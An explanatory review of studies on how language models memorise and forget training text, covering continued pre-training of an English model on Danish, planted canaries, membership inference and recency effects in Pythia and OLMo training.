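The researchers recovered much of the English text by starting each output with a single common English word. This raised DFM Decoder's NVR on the Common Pile from 0.0072 to 0.0286, compared with 0.0338 for Comma with the same cues. The apparent loss shrank from 80% to about 15%.

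The one-word cue narrowed the gap less for long copies. DFM Decoder's R50 was 6.5%, against 10.9% for Comma, and its ALS was 18.6 tokens, against 29.1. One word may not be enough to keep the model in English, and some outputs may still have been Danish because several of the most common English words, including "for", "at", "have" and "her", are also Danish words. The model may also begin different kinds of English document than before. In either case, the remaining 40% gap in R50 is a poor estimate of how much text the weights have lost, because a 50-token English opening reduces it to 16%.

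Some scores rose after continued pre-training. With everyday English sentences as prompts, FMR rose from 0.14% to 0.57% and NVR from 0.0023 to 0.0061, and both increases were significant. Yet the share of outputs with a long copy fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, and full matches of at least 50 tokens fell from one in 10,000 outputs to none. The extra full matches were evidently short, commonplace outputs. With the one-word cue, the total number of full matches doubled, but the number with at least 50 tokens halved. Judged by FMR without a minimum length, the model would have appeared to leak more after continued pre-training.

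Long copies fell proportionally more in ordinary use than under attack. After sentences that resembled the training data, R50 fell by about a third, from 2.1% (1.8 to 2.5) to 1.4% (1.1 to 1.7). So a user who isn't trying to extract anything is less likely to receive a long piece of the Common Pile from DFM Decoder than from Comma, but someone who has the opening of a document can still extract almost as much from DFM Decoder as from Comma.

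### All of the loss came early

The developers also released the checkpoints from the end of the first two stages. Under the prefix attack, Comma's NVR on the Common Pile fell from 0.0291 to 0.0259 after the first stage of Danish training, and was 0.0268 after the second and 0.0260 at the end. ALS fell from 32.5 tokens to 29.8 after the first stage, and was 30.2 at both later checkpoints. The model lost some recall within the first ten billion tokens and no more over the next twenty billion.

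Barmina and colleagues made 30 comparisons between the earlier checkpoints and the final model, across all measures and kinds of prompt. Six differences were significant, but some were increases and some decreases. In the June version, ALS was identical to two decimal places at all three checkpoints, for every kind of prompt and both corpora. This is implausible for three models with different weights, and the revised figures vary.

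Recall plateaued, so new text did not displace old text at a steady rate, and the 10% loss from 30 billion tokens does not imply a 20% loss from 60 billion. Replay may have preserved recall of the remaining text, or the learning rate may have been too low to erase it. Most of the change may also have happened in the first few thousand steps, as the model adjusted to a new mixture, but there is no checkpoint from that period to test this.

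### The missing control

The comparison can't show how much of the loss was due to the Danish text. Measuring that would require training Comma for another 30 billion tokens on the Common Pile alone, with the same batches and learning rates, and comparing that model with DFM Decoder.

Without an English-only control, the before-and-after figures could overstate or understate how much the Danish mixture reduced recall. The control might lose some recall too. Kandpal and colleagues made the final Comma model by averaging ten checkpoints from the cool-down, when the learning rate was falling to zero, and further training in any language moves the weights away from that average. If the control also lost 10%, Danish would not be the cause. But 30 billion more tokens of familiar text could equally well raise the control's recall, because repetition strengthens memorisation. In that case, the Danish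 mixture reduced recall by more than the before-and-after figures show.

A run on Danish alone would also help, since it would show how much recall the replay protected. Another test needs no new training. The 1,000 prompts could be split by whether their source was part of the replayed data. If replay explains the plateau, recall should fall less for the replayed sources than for the others.

The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, of one size and with one change of language. In the June version, Barmina and colleagues noted that new text in the same language might have a different effect. For example, English legal documents can start with the same words as English web pages, so training on them could change how the model continues those words, while Danish newspapers don't overlap with the web pages in this way.

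DFM Decoder's short, gentle run with replay also made it easy for the model to retain old text. The German experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues was much harsher, with a high learning rate and a far longer second run, but they didn't test recall of training passages. DFM Decoder's result therefore doesn't show that a model trained like theirs would keep nine-tenths of its verbatim recall.

### What the model memorises from the new corpus

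DFM Decoder memorised more Danish text as its recall of English text fell. Barmina and colleagues prompted the three checkpoints with the openings of documents from Dynaword, the Danish corpus. NVR was 0.038 after the first stage, 0.043 after the second and 0.046 at the end. ALS rose from 22.8 to 24.1 and then 25.4 tokens. In June they had reported that recall of Danish was flat across the stages, but this larger test showed an increase.

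By the end of training, 10.1% of DFM Decoder's outputs contained a long passage copied from Dynaword, close to the 11.4% for the Common Pile. For Danish, it reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 1.04% of outputs, about half its rate for English. It had trained on only about 20 billion tokens of Danish, from a collection of about seven billion, so it had seen a typical Danish text roughly two or three times. Much of the text it reproduced came from formulaic notices in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers, which advertised auctions and rentals or summoned people to the settlement of an estate.

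The researchers didn't run the same prefix attack on Comma, so there is no baseline for Danish recall. Some of the 0.038 after the first stage may be stock phrases that any model with a little Danish could guess. The later increase is better evidence of memorisation, although a model that is getting better at old-fashioned Danish would also guess more of those phrases. The results for the two corpora suggest that the run increased the amount of text the model can recite, because it kept about nine-tenths of Comma's recall of the Common Pile and added recall of Danish documents.

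Other studies have measured memorisation of the new corpus without testing the old one. In *Quantifying Memorization in Continual Pre-training with Japanese General or Industry-Specific Corpora*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2025) trained two versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model on Japanese text, one on 1.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 700 million tokens of financial news from the newspaper publisher Nikkei. They made four passes over each corpus. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They note that LoRA may lead to less memorisation than ordinary training.

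Researchers prompted each model with the first 200 characters of 1,000 training articles and counted how many characters it got right before its first mistake. For Nikkei articles, the average rose from 1.0 to about 1.6 characters, and the longest match rose from 15 to 27. For Wikipedia, the average rose from 1.34 to 1.53. Most of the increase came in the first 1,000 steps, before the model had finished one pass through the corpus.

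Takahashi and Ishihara conclude that specialised text is at greater risk, since recall rose more for Nikkei than for Wikipedia. But the two averages ended almost equal. Nikkei started lower, probably because Llama 3 had already trained on Wikipedia or similar text, as they suggest. Their examples also fall far short of verbatim memorisation, if that means a 50-token copy. The longest Nikkei match they show is the official name of the 2021 United Nations climate conference, which a model could have learned from hundreds of different articles.

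They also tried membership inference. The usual score is the probability that the method ranks a random training article above a random article from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. Their best result was 0.689, on Nikkei, but the training articles dated from 2010 to 2022 and the outside articles from 2023. A model trained on financial news from one period will also predict other news from that period better, whether or not it has memorised a particular article. The Wikipedia test avoids this problem because both groups of articles came from the same collection. There, a method that compares losses did hardly better than guessing on the shortest texts, going from 0.506 to 0.513.

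*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) found no clear increase in verbatim recall after continued pre-training. It describes a collection of 41 billion tokens from Portuguese websites and AMALIA, a version of the multilingual model EuroLLM trained further on this text. The researchers prompted AMALIA with the first half of a document and compared its greedy continuation with the second half. In more than 99% of cases, the longest match was six consecutive words or fewer, and AMALIA's scores were similar to EuroLLM's.

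The Portuguese and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. DFM Decoder reproduced the next 50 tokens of a Danish document in about 1% of outputs, so it also failed in about 99%. A failure rate of "over 99%" is therefore compatible with a memorisation rate about as high as the one Barmina and colleagues detected. AMALIA's similarity to its base model is stronger evidence that it memorised little, but an average over all documents could still hide a few that it memorised well.

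Memorisation of new text rises much faster when the new corpus is small and the model sees it many times. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models on at most 5,000 samples for up to eight passes. This is a far smaller scale than continued pre-training, but their "domain adaptation" runs used the same next-token objective on text without instructions. They prompted the models with 12 to 20 tokens of a training sample and checked whether the models reproduced the next 20 exactly. Without countermeasures, the average rate of exact reproduction was 12.2% for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, 21.8% for one with 12 billion and 25.7% for Llama 3 with 70 billion.

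These percentages aren't comparable with DFM Decoder's 1.04%, because 20-token endings are easier to guess than the 50-token endings in the Danish test. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the model had reached its best perplexity on fresh text. Stopping training when that perplexity stops improving may therefore be too late to prevent the model from memorising many samples.

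Slack and Al Moubayed counted how many sequences of four to six tokens an output shared with the true ending, in any order. Samples that the model would memorise on the next pass usually scored higher on this count. Stopping when the average score reached 20% cut the memorisation rate of the smaller Pythia model from 12.2% to 5.5%, but lowered task performance by about seven points. They cut the rate to 3.7%, with a smaller loss of performance, by adding a penalty during training whenever the model became much more confident about such a sequence than the original model had been.

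In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, financial and news text were among the least memorised categories, while medical text, questions and lists of names were among the most. This is further reason to doubt that Takahashi and Ishihara's result reflects something special about financial news. Slack and Al Moubayed tracked only the new samples, but the Pythia models' original corpus is public, so researchers could repeat these runs and measure how much of the older text the models still reproduce after each pass.

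## How quickly are planted examples forgotten?

The Danish comparison couldn't separate text that Comma had memorised from text that any good English model might have guessed. Researchers can separate the two by planting text in the training data. They train two models in the same way, except that only one sees the planted text. The other shows how well a model can guess that text without having seen it.

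Suppose researchers invent a letter and plant twenty copies of it in one model's training data. That model then has a loss of 1.0 on the letter, and its twin, trained without the letter, has a loss of 3.0. The gap of 2.0 is the effect of the twenty copies. After both models train on the same clean text for another 10,000 steps, the losses are 2.6 and 3.1. The gap has shrunk to 0.5, so three-quarters of the effect has gone. Without the twin, the researchers would see only a rise from 1.0 to 2.6 and wouldn't know how high the loss would be if the model had forgotten the letter completely.

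### Forgetting as a failed attack

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, define forgetting of a training example by the success rate of a particular attack, such as membership inference. A model has forgotten an example to level *α* after *k* steps if, *k* steps after it last trained on the example, the attack's success rate is at most *α*. Random guessing about whether a model was trained on an example is right half the time, so for membership inference an *α* of 50% means complete forgetting, as far as that attack can detect.

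The definition refers to a particular attack, so a better attack may detect an example that a weaker one misses. Unlearning is a stricter standard, because it requires every possible attack to fail. Under the definition, an example that the model never memorised is also forgotten after zero steps, so a forgetting time means little unless the attack worked well at the start.

Jagielski and colleagues plant their examples in two ways. In the first, called Poison, the training data includes the examples from the start, and the researchers remove them after a set number of steps. This suits small datasets that a model goes through many times. In the second, called Inject, the model trains on clean data up to a chosen step, then on the planted examples, and then on clean data again. This suits a large corpus that the model goes through only once. In both designs, the researchers repeatedly attack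 the model as it trains on the clean data and compare it with a matching model trained without the planted examples.

### How many guesses would an attacker need?

For speech and text, the planted examples are canaries, and the measure is exposure. The researchers draw each canary at random from a large set *S* of possible canaries. They then sort the whole set by the model's loss, lowest first, and note the position (rank) of the canary *s* that they really planted:

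$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |S| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

where |*S*| is the number of possible canaries. If a model has never seen a canary, it typically lands near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of 1. Each further bit halves the number of guesses that an attacker needs when working down the list. Some canaries are easy for any model, so the researchers first subtract the average loss of reference models that trained without canaries.

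In the speech experiment, which used a system that transcribes recordings, the canaries were nonsense sentences of seven or ten random words read by a synthetic voice. Their average exposure fell from 14.0, when the researchers removed them after 50,000 steps, to 5.6 after another 10,000 steps. If there were about a million possible canaries (2^20), the planted one would have dropped from 64th place to about 21,600th. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that the canaries had become 330 times harder to guess. After 40,000 more steps, the exposure was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen.

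These results are for canaries with 20 copies in the training data. Training made many passes over the data, so the model was trained on each canary far more than 20 times, but it still lost nearly all detectable trace of each one within 50,000 steps.

The results for the language model were much less informative. The model had 110 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as Comma, and was trained on a large web corpus for a single pass. Its canaries were strings of random tokens, each appearing between one and 100 times. Exposure rose to only about 2 and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps, about an eighth of the run. An exposure of 2 puts a canary in the top quarter of the list, but the model would need a much higher exposure to recite it. The model therefore quickly forgot canaries it had barely learned, and the experiment can't show how long it would have retained a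 passage it had memorised.

The researchers put all the copies of a canary into a single batch, which probably contributed to this weak memorisation. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, so a hundred copies of a canary influenced only one adjustment, whereas a hundred copies of a licence notice scattered through a corpus would influence about a hundred.

### Detecting images from their loss

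Image classifiers don't generate text, so Jagielski and colleagues tested them with membership inference. The simplest version labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low, but this makes many mistakes because some images are easy for any model. They therefore compared the model's score for each image with the score from a checkpoint saved just before they planted the images. This is a deliberately harsh test of forgetting, since few real attackers would have such a checkpoint.

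The researchers planted one batch of images, repeated ten times, in epoch 50 of a 90-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the data, about 5,000 steps here). Ten epochs later, the attack's precision had fallen to about 65%. Precision is the share of images flagged as training data that really were training data, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers had set the attack to wrongly flag 10% of unseen images, so 65% precision means it caught about 19% of the planted ones. After 50,000 steps, the attack missed most of the planted images, but the group as a whole was still detectable.

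About 20,000 steps after planting, membership inference still had a precision of 70% on images repeated ten times. The model's accuracy on those images had stopped falling, which by itself would suggest that the model had forgotten them. Testing whether the model gives the right answer can therefore miss remaining memorisation, just as greedy decoding can miss a passage to which the model still assigns a high probability.

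### Repetition, difficulty and the learning rate

Repetition had the clearest effect on how long the models remembered planted examples. Images repeated ten times were still easier to detect after 20,000 steps than images shown once were after 200. Speech and text canaries with more copies also started with higher exposure and returned to chance more slowly. Part of this effect arises because examples count as forgotten when an attack's success falls to a fixed level, and strongly memorised examples start further above that level.

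The image models also forgot hard images more slowly than easy ones, where a hard image is one on which a fully trained model has a high loss. Training on an easy image changes the model little because the model already handles it well. For text, this suggests that an odd string such as a password could stay detectable for longer than an ordinary sentence repeated the same number of times, provided the model memorised the string at all.

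Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect on forgetting, but lowering it partway through had a large one. In their image training, the researchers cut the rate to a tenth at epoch 60. Images planted in epoch 59 were still easy to detect 14,000 steps later, but the model forgot those planted in epoch 60 unusually fast. The images from epoch 59 had moved the weights ten times as far as later images could, so later training overwrote them slowly. By epoch 62, forgetting had returned to its normal speed.

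The Danish run may have benefited from the same effect, because its learning rate was so low that each adjustment was small compared with most of those that had stored the English text. This is an extrapolation from image classifiers, however. The effect also wouldn't have protected text that Comma saw late in its own training, when the learning rate was near zero.

Model size and the point in training at which examples were planted made little consistent difference. The largest image model took longer than the smaller ones to forget hard images, but size hardly mattered for images of medium difficulty. In the language model, canaries planted a tenth of the way through training were forgotten about as quickly as those planted halfway through. These results are all from 2022 and from small models, and most involve images or speech, so they are better evidence of what affects forgetting than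 of how many steps a present-day language model would take to forget an example.

### Does forgetting level off?

A model might never lose the last traces of a text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported that forgetting slows as memorisation approaches a floor, which they call the forgetting baseline. They trained language models of various sizes, up to 13 billion weights, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. During training, they showed the model a batch of held-back articles once, then resumed normal training and tracked the share of tokens in those articles that the model predicted correctly, given the true text before each one.

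That share fell quickly at first and then barely changed. It settled at a higher level in larger models, so the researchers conclude that larger models forget less. This level was almost the same whether they inserted the articles in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data. Showing the articles several times in a row raised it by around a hundredth, but spacing the repetitions out changed it by only around a thousandth.

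But Tirumala and colleagues didn't subtract the score of a twin. A larger model predicts more tokens correctly in any Wikipedia article, including one it has never seen, so its floor would be higher even if it had completely forgotten the inserted articles. In many of these experiments, the model's perplexity also kept rising after the share of correct predictions had settled, so a flat score doesn't mean that the model has stopped changing.

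The floor may also depend on reusing the same training text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted multiple-choice exam questions in the training data of small language models. Instead of training a twin, they compared each model's results on the planted questions with its results on 10,000 similar questions kept out of the data. One model with 124 million weights saw the planted questions early in training, some of them 144 times. After about 12 billion tokens of new, clean text, it did no better on them than on the held-out questions. When the researchers instead trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss between the two sets of questions settled above zero. WikiText-103 is almost exactly that size, so repetition is a likely explanation for a floor in the earlier experiment, if there was one.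 Continued pre-training mostly uses new text, so repetition shouldn't cause a floor there.

Bordt and colleagues also tested a model of about Comma's size. They trained an unfinished checkpoint of OLMo-7B on four copies of each question from four exams, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 further steps on OLMo's ordinary training data, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The remaining gain was about two points on two of the exams and no longer statistically significant on the other two. A one-billion-weight version lost its gain along nearly the same curve, but over about a sixth as many tokens. The larger model also has about six times as many weights, so tokens per weight may be a better measure of how much a run erases than tokens alone.

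The Danish run was very short by that measure, with about four tokens per weight. The 124-million-weight model took about 100 tokens per weight to forget questions planted 144 times. This makes it less surprising that DFM Decoder kept most of what Comma had memorised, even without considering its low learning rate and replay. But choosing the right answer to an exam question is a very different task from reciting 50 tokens, and Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to random strings or private data.

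The timing of the copies also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk spread exam questions evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per weight. Four copies raised its final accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. So 144 copies had a clear effect when they were spread through to the end of training, but not when they all came early and a long stretch of clean text followed. Bordt and colleagues also found that evenly spread questions had a stronger effect than questions clustered near the end. This contradicts the tiny effect of spacing that Tirumala and colleagues measured, although in a very different setting.

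### Hubble's twin models

The Hubble models bring these experiments closer to current practice. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with one billion or eight billion weights, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on clean web text, and the perturbed model trained on almost the same text with extra passages inserted. The passages came from books, Wikipedia articles, biographies, court cases, chat logs and exams. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that overlapped with the passages. The insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one.

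To study forgetting, the researchers trained six more one-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens each. Two received all the insertions in one half of training, and four received them in one quarter. The model that saw them only in the first quarter showed no memorisation of them at the end of training. The model that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread over the whole run. The researchers also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on Wikipedia passages and reworded news sentences, each inserted 256 times. In all four models that received the insertions in one quarter, both scores rose while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last one and then declined.

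This is the clearest evidence that a language model can forget heavily repeated natural text without anybody trying to remove it. The first-quarter model was subsequently trained on about 75 billion tokens of clean text, or about 60 per weight. This is similar in scale to the run in which Bordt and colleagues saw the effect of 144 copies fade.

A finished model such as Comma may retain its training text for longer during continued pre-training than the first-quarter model did. A model in the first quarter of its training is still learning basic English, and Bordt and colleagues cite evidence that models at this stage forget individual examples faster. Fitting 256 copies into a quarter of the run also puts them four times closer together than spreading them over the whole run would, so the last-quarter model's strong recall may reflect dense repetition as well as recency. Density can't explain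 why the first-quarter model forgot, because its copies were equally dense.

In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on some exams. For Wikipedia passages, it took four copies to affect the loss and 16 for the model to reproduce text word for word. At 16 copies, an attacker who knew most of a biography could supply a missing detail almost every time. With the same insertions in the larger corpus, nearly all scores in every category rose more slowly with the number of copies. In that corpus, the copies were further apart and the model trained on more clean text after the last one.

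The number of copies needed for a passage to leave a detectable trace depends on the kind of text. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues report how well a loss-based membership inference attack separates inserted passages from ones that were never inserted. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Books, 1B | Books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Exam questions, 1B | Exam questions, 8B |
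|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model was not trained on any of these passages, yet the same attack on its eight-billion-weight version scored between 0.46 and 0.545, depending on which passages fell into each group. A score of 0.54 for a single copy is therefore indistinguishable from noise. Biographies are detectable sooner than book passages in both models, perhaps because they contain random identifiers and email addresses that nobody could guess. The attack is of limited use for studying how models forget rare text, since it can barely detect single copies.

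### Does planted text behave like real text?

Some canaries are easier to memorise than others, so the choice of canary affects any estimate of how long a model remembers. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared three kinds and found that the model memorised strings of rare tokens most easily, then text written by a language model, then random tokens. Jagielski and colleagues used random tokens for their language model, which may be another reason exposure never rose much above chance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares random canaries with repeated children's stories and cautions that the canaries may be less representative of the documents that language models memorise.

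How a canary appears in training also affects whether a model can recall it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on invented secrets. When the input already contained the secret, a model could learn to copy it from there but still fail to recall it when it was removed from the input, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable if the model had to predict the secret from the surrounding words. Changing when a canary appeared, or which other canaries appeared with it, also changed the results substantially, even though no copies were added. Wei and colleagues checked for interference between categories of insertions by training models with only one category, and found little.

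Hubble's insertions are closer to real data than random strings, because most are ordinary prose placed between ordinary documents. But the researchers removed overlapping web pages, whereas real passages often have related text elsewhere in the corpus, such as quotations, revised versions and other accounts of the same facts. This related text could help a model remember a passage after the exact copies stop. The effect was strong in one of Hubble's tests, where the researchers inserted some items from a set of language puzzles and kept others out, without noticing that many shared a first sentence. The perturbed models solved more than half of the puzzles they had never seen, while the standard models solved almost none. In another run, the researchers planted a different paraphrase of a biography each time instead of exact copies, and the model could still supply personal details. A model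 that has lost the exact wording of a text may therefore still retain its content.

Natural text is also more varied than a set of planted passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* compares common and rare memorised sequences in the Pythia models' training corpus. Other training data works against the memory of the common sequences, which is why the models need so many copies to learn them. The planted experiments, however, found that more copies slow forgetting. The two findings are compatible because the experiments vary the number of copies of similar texts. Common and rare texts in a real corpus, such as licence notices and private letters, also differ in other ways that may affect how quickly they are forgotten.

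The relative results are therefore more likely to carry over to real text than the forgetting times. More copies slowed forgetting in images, speech and text. In the Danish comparison, passages with many copies also declined less than single-copy ones. But the number of steps needed to forget a canary depends on the canary, the model and the learning rate.

In all of these language-model experiments, training continued on the same kind of text after the planted text stopped, whereas continued pre-training changes the data mixture. The Hubble models are public, so researchers could continue training a perturbed model and its standard counterpart on Danish, with and without replay, and track how quickly the difference between them shrinks. They could also add the English-only control that the Danish comparison lacked.

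## Does text seen early in ordinary pre-training fade?

The planted passages faded once copies of them stopped appearing in the training data. Researchers can look for the same pattern in ordinary text if a developer has published the corpus, the order of the training data, and checkpoints saved during training. If training keeps overwriting older text, passages from the end of the run should be easier to extract than passages from the start. Researchers call this a recency effect.

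Published studies seem to contradict each other on whether early text fades. One found that a text's position in training makes no difference, several found that late text is recalled best, and one advised developers to put sensitive text in the middle of training. The results differ mostly because the researchers sorted different things and used different definitions of memorised.

### The case against a recency effect

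Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of models built for such studies, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the Pile, an English corpus, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. For each version of the corpus, they trained every model on the same sequences in the same order over 143,000 steps, and 154 checkpoints of each model are public.

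Several of the researchers expected late text to be memorised more, because the model has had less time to absorb it into its general knowledge. To find out, they prompted the 12-billion-weight model with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether greedy decoding gave the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch. If position doesn't matter, these counts should vary only by chance around one fixed average λ, and the probability of finding *k* memorised sequences in a batch should follow the Poisson formula:

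$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The counts fitted this formula very well, with and without the near-duplicates. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect, so a developer can't protect a sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or end of training.

However, a good Poisson fit is only weak evidence against a gradual trend. Suppose the average rose steadily from 9 memorised sequences per batch at the start of training to 11 at the end. The variance of the counts would be 10.33 instead of the 10 a Poisson distribution would give, and few people would notice the difference on a graph. Comparing the first tenth of training with the last would be a much more sensitive test.

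Duplicates are a bigger problem, because most memorised passages appear more than once in the training data, and a sequence's position shows only when the model saw that copy. If a passage has 20 copies scattered at random, the last one comes, on average, 95% of the way through training, whichever copy the researchers test. A model could therefore forget everything it hadn't seen for a while and still show nearly the same recall at every position.

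### Sorting passages by their last appearance

Kiyomaru, Sugiura and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, searched the corpus for the last training step at which each passage appeared. They sampled about 30,000 passages of 50 tokens for each of two model families, Pythia and LLM-jp, the latter trained mainly on Japanese and English. The largest models had 12 and 13 billion weights. They prompted each model with 50 to 950 tokens of the text preceding each passage.

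Passages that were missing from late training were less likely to be memorised, even when they had appeared in 11 to 100 documents. This held for both families, and also when the researchers counted close copies as memorised.

The grouping of passages probably exaggerates the effect. One group contains passages with 1 to 10 copies and another contains those with 11 to 100, and within each group the last copy tends to come later for passages with more copies. In a shuffled corpus, a passage with 11 copies has a 31% chance of missing the last tenth of training, but one with 50 copies has only a 0.5% chance. The passages in the 11-to-100 group that were absent from the end were therefore mostly ones with little more than ten copies, which models recall less often anyway. Comparing passages with exactly the same number of copies would separate the effect of recency from that of repetition.

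Near-copies could hide part of a real effect, because a search for exact matches may date a passage to early in training even though the model saw a slightly different version near the end. One of the researchers examined passages that the models reproduced closely despite few exact copies in the training data, and found that most had many near-copies, such as code with different variable names or property advertisements with different town names. The models rarely reproduced a passage closely if it had no near-copies. When they did, the cases the researchers classified usually came from text repeated in the prompt or from a regular pattern such as a numbered list.

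### Early checkpoints and early text

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested 1.2 million document openings from the corpus of OLMo-7B at 112 checkpoints, again with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. They report that memorisation is highest early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle, where they tentatively recommend putting sensitive data.

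Their results don't support that advice, because they couldn't find the order of OLMo's training data. "Early" in their study refers to an early checkpoint, not to when the model was trained on a particular text.

The peak at the end also comes from how they selected the sequences. The graph includes only sequences that the final model recalls, so it is bound to favour that model. When they instead selected sequences recalled three-quarters of the way through training, the peak moved to that checkpoint. They acknowledge this bias. The total number of sequences recalled shows no dip followed by a sharp rise, at least over the last quarter of training. It was 24,687 at the three-quarter point and 26,423 at the end.

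Leybzon and Kervadec also found that text recalled early tends to last, and they describe it as "crystallised". The first checkpoint after the start of training recalled 3,096 of the test sequences, and the final model still recalled 94% of those. But by that first checkpoint the model had trained on only about 1% of the corpus, which would include about 13,000 of the test sequences if the data was well shuffled. If it had learned all 3,096 from that 1%, it would have memorised about a quarter of those 13,000 sequences, whereas the final model recalled only 2.2% of the whole test set. Most of the 3,096 were more likely common phrases, or text with copies in many documents. Such text is easy to continue at any stage of training, so it would seem permanent.

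*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports a result from Pythia that supports the same conclusion. Sequences that the final one-billion-weight model recalls already had a lower loss than other sequences after less than 1% of training. For rare sequences, with at most five copies, the gap appeared by step 1,000 of 143,000, when the model would have encountered fewer than 4% of them. Some of the text that the usual test later counts as memorised must therefore start out as simply easier to predict.

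### Passages that come and go

During training, OLMo often lost sequences and later recalled them again. Of the 24,687 sequences it recalled at the three-quarter point, it had failed to recall 4,722 at the previous checkpoint and failed to recall 4,538 at the next. Only 129 of the newly recalled sequences had never been recalled before, and only 102 of the lost ones were never recalled again. Many sequences were recalled in 15 to 20 separate spells.

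Some of this happens because the test is strict, and one changed token turns a success into a failure. In other cases the model wrote something entirely different for a while and later returned to the exact text. Even the same weights can give different results. *Don't Forget!* rechecked a published list of sequences that the Pythia models had memorised, and 10% to 20% failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

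OLMo lost 18% of its memorised passages between neighbouring checkpoints with no change of language, and gained about as many. If a developer found the same loss after a short Danish run, that alone would not show that the new language was responsible. To show forgetting, the developer would need to find that the total had fallen, or that more passages had disappeared than in a similar run on the old data.

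### What likelihood reveals

Changes in likelihood show the effect of order more clearly than exact recall does. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measured how much a model's loss on a batch of text fell between the checkpoint just before it trained on that batch and some later checkpoint. From this they subtracted the fall on text that the model never trained on:

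$$\text{memorisation} = (\ell^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}} - \ell^{\text{trained}}_{\text{later}}) - (\ell^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{before}} - \ell^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{later}})$$

where ℓ is the average loss. For example, if the loss on the batch falls from 2.50 to 2.30 while the loss on unseen text falls from 2.52 to 2.35, the model has improved by 0.17 in general, and the remaining 0.03 is the lasting effect of having trained on that batch. The unseen text does the job of the twin model in the planted experiments, at far less expense.

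Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 14,000 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones, using the Pythia models' first pass through the deduplicated Pile. Training on a batch immediately lowered the loss on it, but most of that advantage then disappeared. The remaining advantage levelled off after about 25,000 steps. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, text seen around step 60,000 kept roughly a quarter to a third of its initial advantage. At the end of the pass, the most recent batches were remembered best, and many of the older ones no longer had a statistically detectable effect.

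Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes a simple check. At step 80,000, a Pythia model's loss was lowest on text from step 75,000, followed by text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on text from step 100,000, which the model hadn't reached yet. A model trained on the same batches in a different order did not show this ranking.

Potts now thinks the Pythia researchers found no effect of training order because their test required an exact copy, which hid the effect. He first suspected their prompts, which were only the openings of sequences, but later work found that openings carry the strongest traces of training order. His current explanation is plausible because an advantage of 0.04 in loss per token makes a 32-token passage 3.6 times as probable, but will rarely change whether greedy decoding reproduces it exactly. Together with the problem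 of duplicates, this is enough to explain the result without assuming that order has no influence.

Model size can't explain it. Lesci and colleagues found that lasting memorisation was stronger in larger models and absent in the smallest, as Tirumala and colleagues would have predicted. The flat result came from the largest Pythia model.

### Does the learning rate cause it?

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the recency effect. Pythia's rate rose during a short warm-up and then fell smoothly. In their account, a high rate makes the model learn more from each batch but also forget more of the earlier ones, and both effects weaken as the rate falls. Their measurements fit the claim about learning well, since the immediate effect of a batch shrank as the rate fell. The planted images that outlasted their neighbours after a cut in the learning rate also support the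 account.

However, recent text has had less time to fade, and that alone could produce the pattern. If the effect of a batch takes 25,000 steps to level off, text from the last quarter of a 95,000-step pass would stand out even at a constant learning rate. Leybzon and Kervadec thought they had ruled out the learning rate by repeating their study with a Pythia model, which they describe as having no warm-up or decay, but the Pythia models had both. A proper test would train two models on the same data in the same order, one with a falling learning rate and one with a constant rate.

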